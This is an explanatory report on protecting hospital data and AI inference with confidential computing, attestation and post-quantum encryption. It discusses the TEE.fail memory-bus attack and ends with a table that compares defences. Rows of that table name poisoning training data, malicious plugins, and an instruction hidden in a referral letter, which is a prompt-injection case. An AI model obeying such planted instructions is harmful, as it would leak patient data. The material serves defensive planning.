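In confidential computing, the processor decrypts data inside a protected area, the trusted execution environment (TEE), and keeps the area's memory encrypted. The cloud provider's software never has the keys. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a system that combines Intel's TEE technology, TDX, with Nvidia graphics chips and encrypts the data that moves between the main processor and those chips.

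Before sending patient data, the hospital checks the machine through attestation. The hardware measures the software loaded at startup and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The hospital's key management service verifies the signature and compares the measurement with that of the version the hospital approved. It releases the data keys only if the two measurements match. A cloud administrator who starts an altered version of the application therefore gets no keys.

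The loss of speed can be modest. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% drop in output on Nvidia's H100 chips. On ordinary processors, output fell by under 10% and delay rose by up to 20%. Asad and Grunseid found a loss of only 1–3% on the newer B200 chips with careful configuration, but 30–40% with some standard software. They work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they measured only speed, not security.

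In October 2025, researchers published an attack on that security, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker can make a dictionary of encrypted values, watch which ones appear while the processor signs something, and work out the signing key.

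The researchers could use an attestation key taken from one Intel machine to forge attestations for software running without any protection. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A hospital that relied on attestation alone might then release its keys to an attacker's server.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier. They affected an older generation of Intel server processors with DDR4 memory, while the new attack works on later ones with DDR5 (Intel, 2025, *TEE.fail*). Intel regards such physical attacks as outside what its technology promises to prevent. AMD takes the same position and plans no fix (AMD, 2025, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*). The security expert Bruce Schneier objects that physical access is the threat trusted execution environments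 are supposed to cover (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

Intel told the researchers that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so a fix would need new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an older Intel design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it partly because the design was slow.

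The risk this poses to a hospital depends on who might attack it. A criminal on the internet can't put a device into a guarded data centre. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, but a dishonest technician at the cloud provider might manage both. Forged attestations are a wider danger, because the attacker can extract a key from a machine at home and use it elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from particular processors known to be in secure buildings.

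Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes how software alone can extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. A hospital should therefore ask its provider which processor generation it uses. Confidential computing still makes snooping by the provider's staff much harder with little overhead, so it is a worthwhile extra layer. But it doesn't protect against a malicious package in the approved application, because that package runs inside the protected area.

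### Quantum computers and records that last a lifetime

Someone who records the hospital's encrypted traffic today can keep it until a large quantum computer exists. Such a computer could work out the secret in elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman and derive from it the keys that protected each connection. Suppose records must stay secret for *x* years and the hospital needs *y* years to change its encryption. The records are at risk if the computer is built in fewer than *x* + *y* years. For a child's genetic test, *x* might be 80.

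Symmetric ciphers are much less exposed. The best general quantum attack known reduces a 256-bit key to roughly the strength of a 128-bit one, which is still far beyond guessing. The hospital can therefore leave encrypted disks and backups until later, unless it has encrypted their data keys with a public-key method such as RSA. Signatures are less urgent than TLS connections, because an attacker can't forge them until a powerful enough quantum computer exists.

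NIST has published replacements that rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM replaces the key exchange and ML-DSA replaces the signatures. In November 2026 Anthropic published results in lattice mathematics found by an internal Claude model. They include a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows far more slowly than experts had thought possible for an attack. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026) concluded that the algorithm doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption.

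NIST (December 2026) responded on 3 December in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*. It had assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. The same week, US officials urged organisations to switch faster because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat, as The Record (December 2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*

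A hospital therefore has reason to distrust its current key exchange and a smaller reason to be cautious about the replacement. It can combine them in a hybrid exchange, which derives the TLS keys from an elliptic-curve secret and an ML-KEM secret, so an attacker has to break both. Connections that carry whole records between sites should change first, because one recorded connection could expose thousands of patients. CKKS also relies on structured lattices, and NIST's confidence in its standards doesn't establish that the settings used for homomorphic encryption are safe.

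### Attacks and protections compared

The table applies to a hospital that keeps its keys in a separate service and accepts only signatures from the expected publisher. "Narrow access" means requiring a login, giving each program only the records and connections it needs, and blocking its other outgoing traffic. "Limits" means the protection makes the attack less likely to succeed or less harmful.

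| Attack | TLS | Encryption at rest | Model signature | Homomorphic encryption | Confidential computing | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a query on the network | Stops | Does nothing | Does nothing | Stops | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Guessing the topic from packet sizes | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Decrypting recorded traffic with a quantum computer | Stops only with post-quantum key exchange | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits | Does nothing | Does nothing |
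| Stealing a disk or backup | Does nothing | Stops | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Querying an open database | Does nothing | Limits, with field encryption | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Stops |
| Reading the model server's memory as a cloud administrator | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Stops | Limits | Does nothing |
| Changing a signed model on the hub | Does nothing | Does nothing | Stops | Does nothing | Limits, if attestation covers the model | Limits |
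| Poisoning the training data | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |
| Publishing a malicious package through the official pipeline | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |
| Copying data through a malicious plugin | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |
| Hiding an instruction in a referral letter | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |
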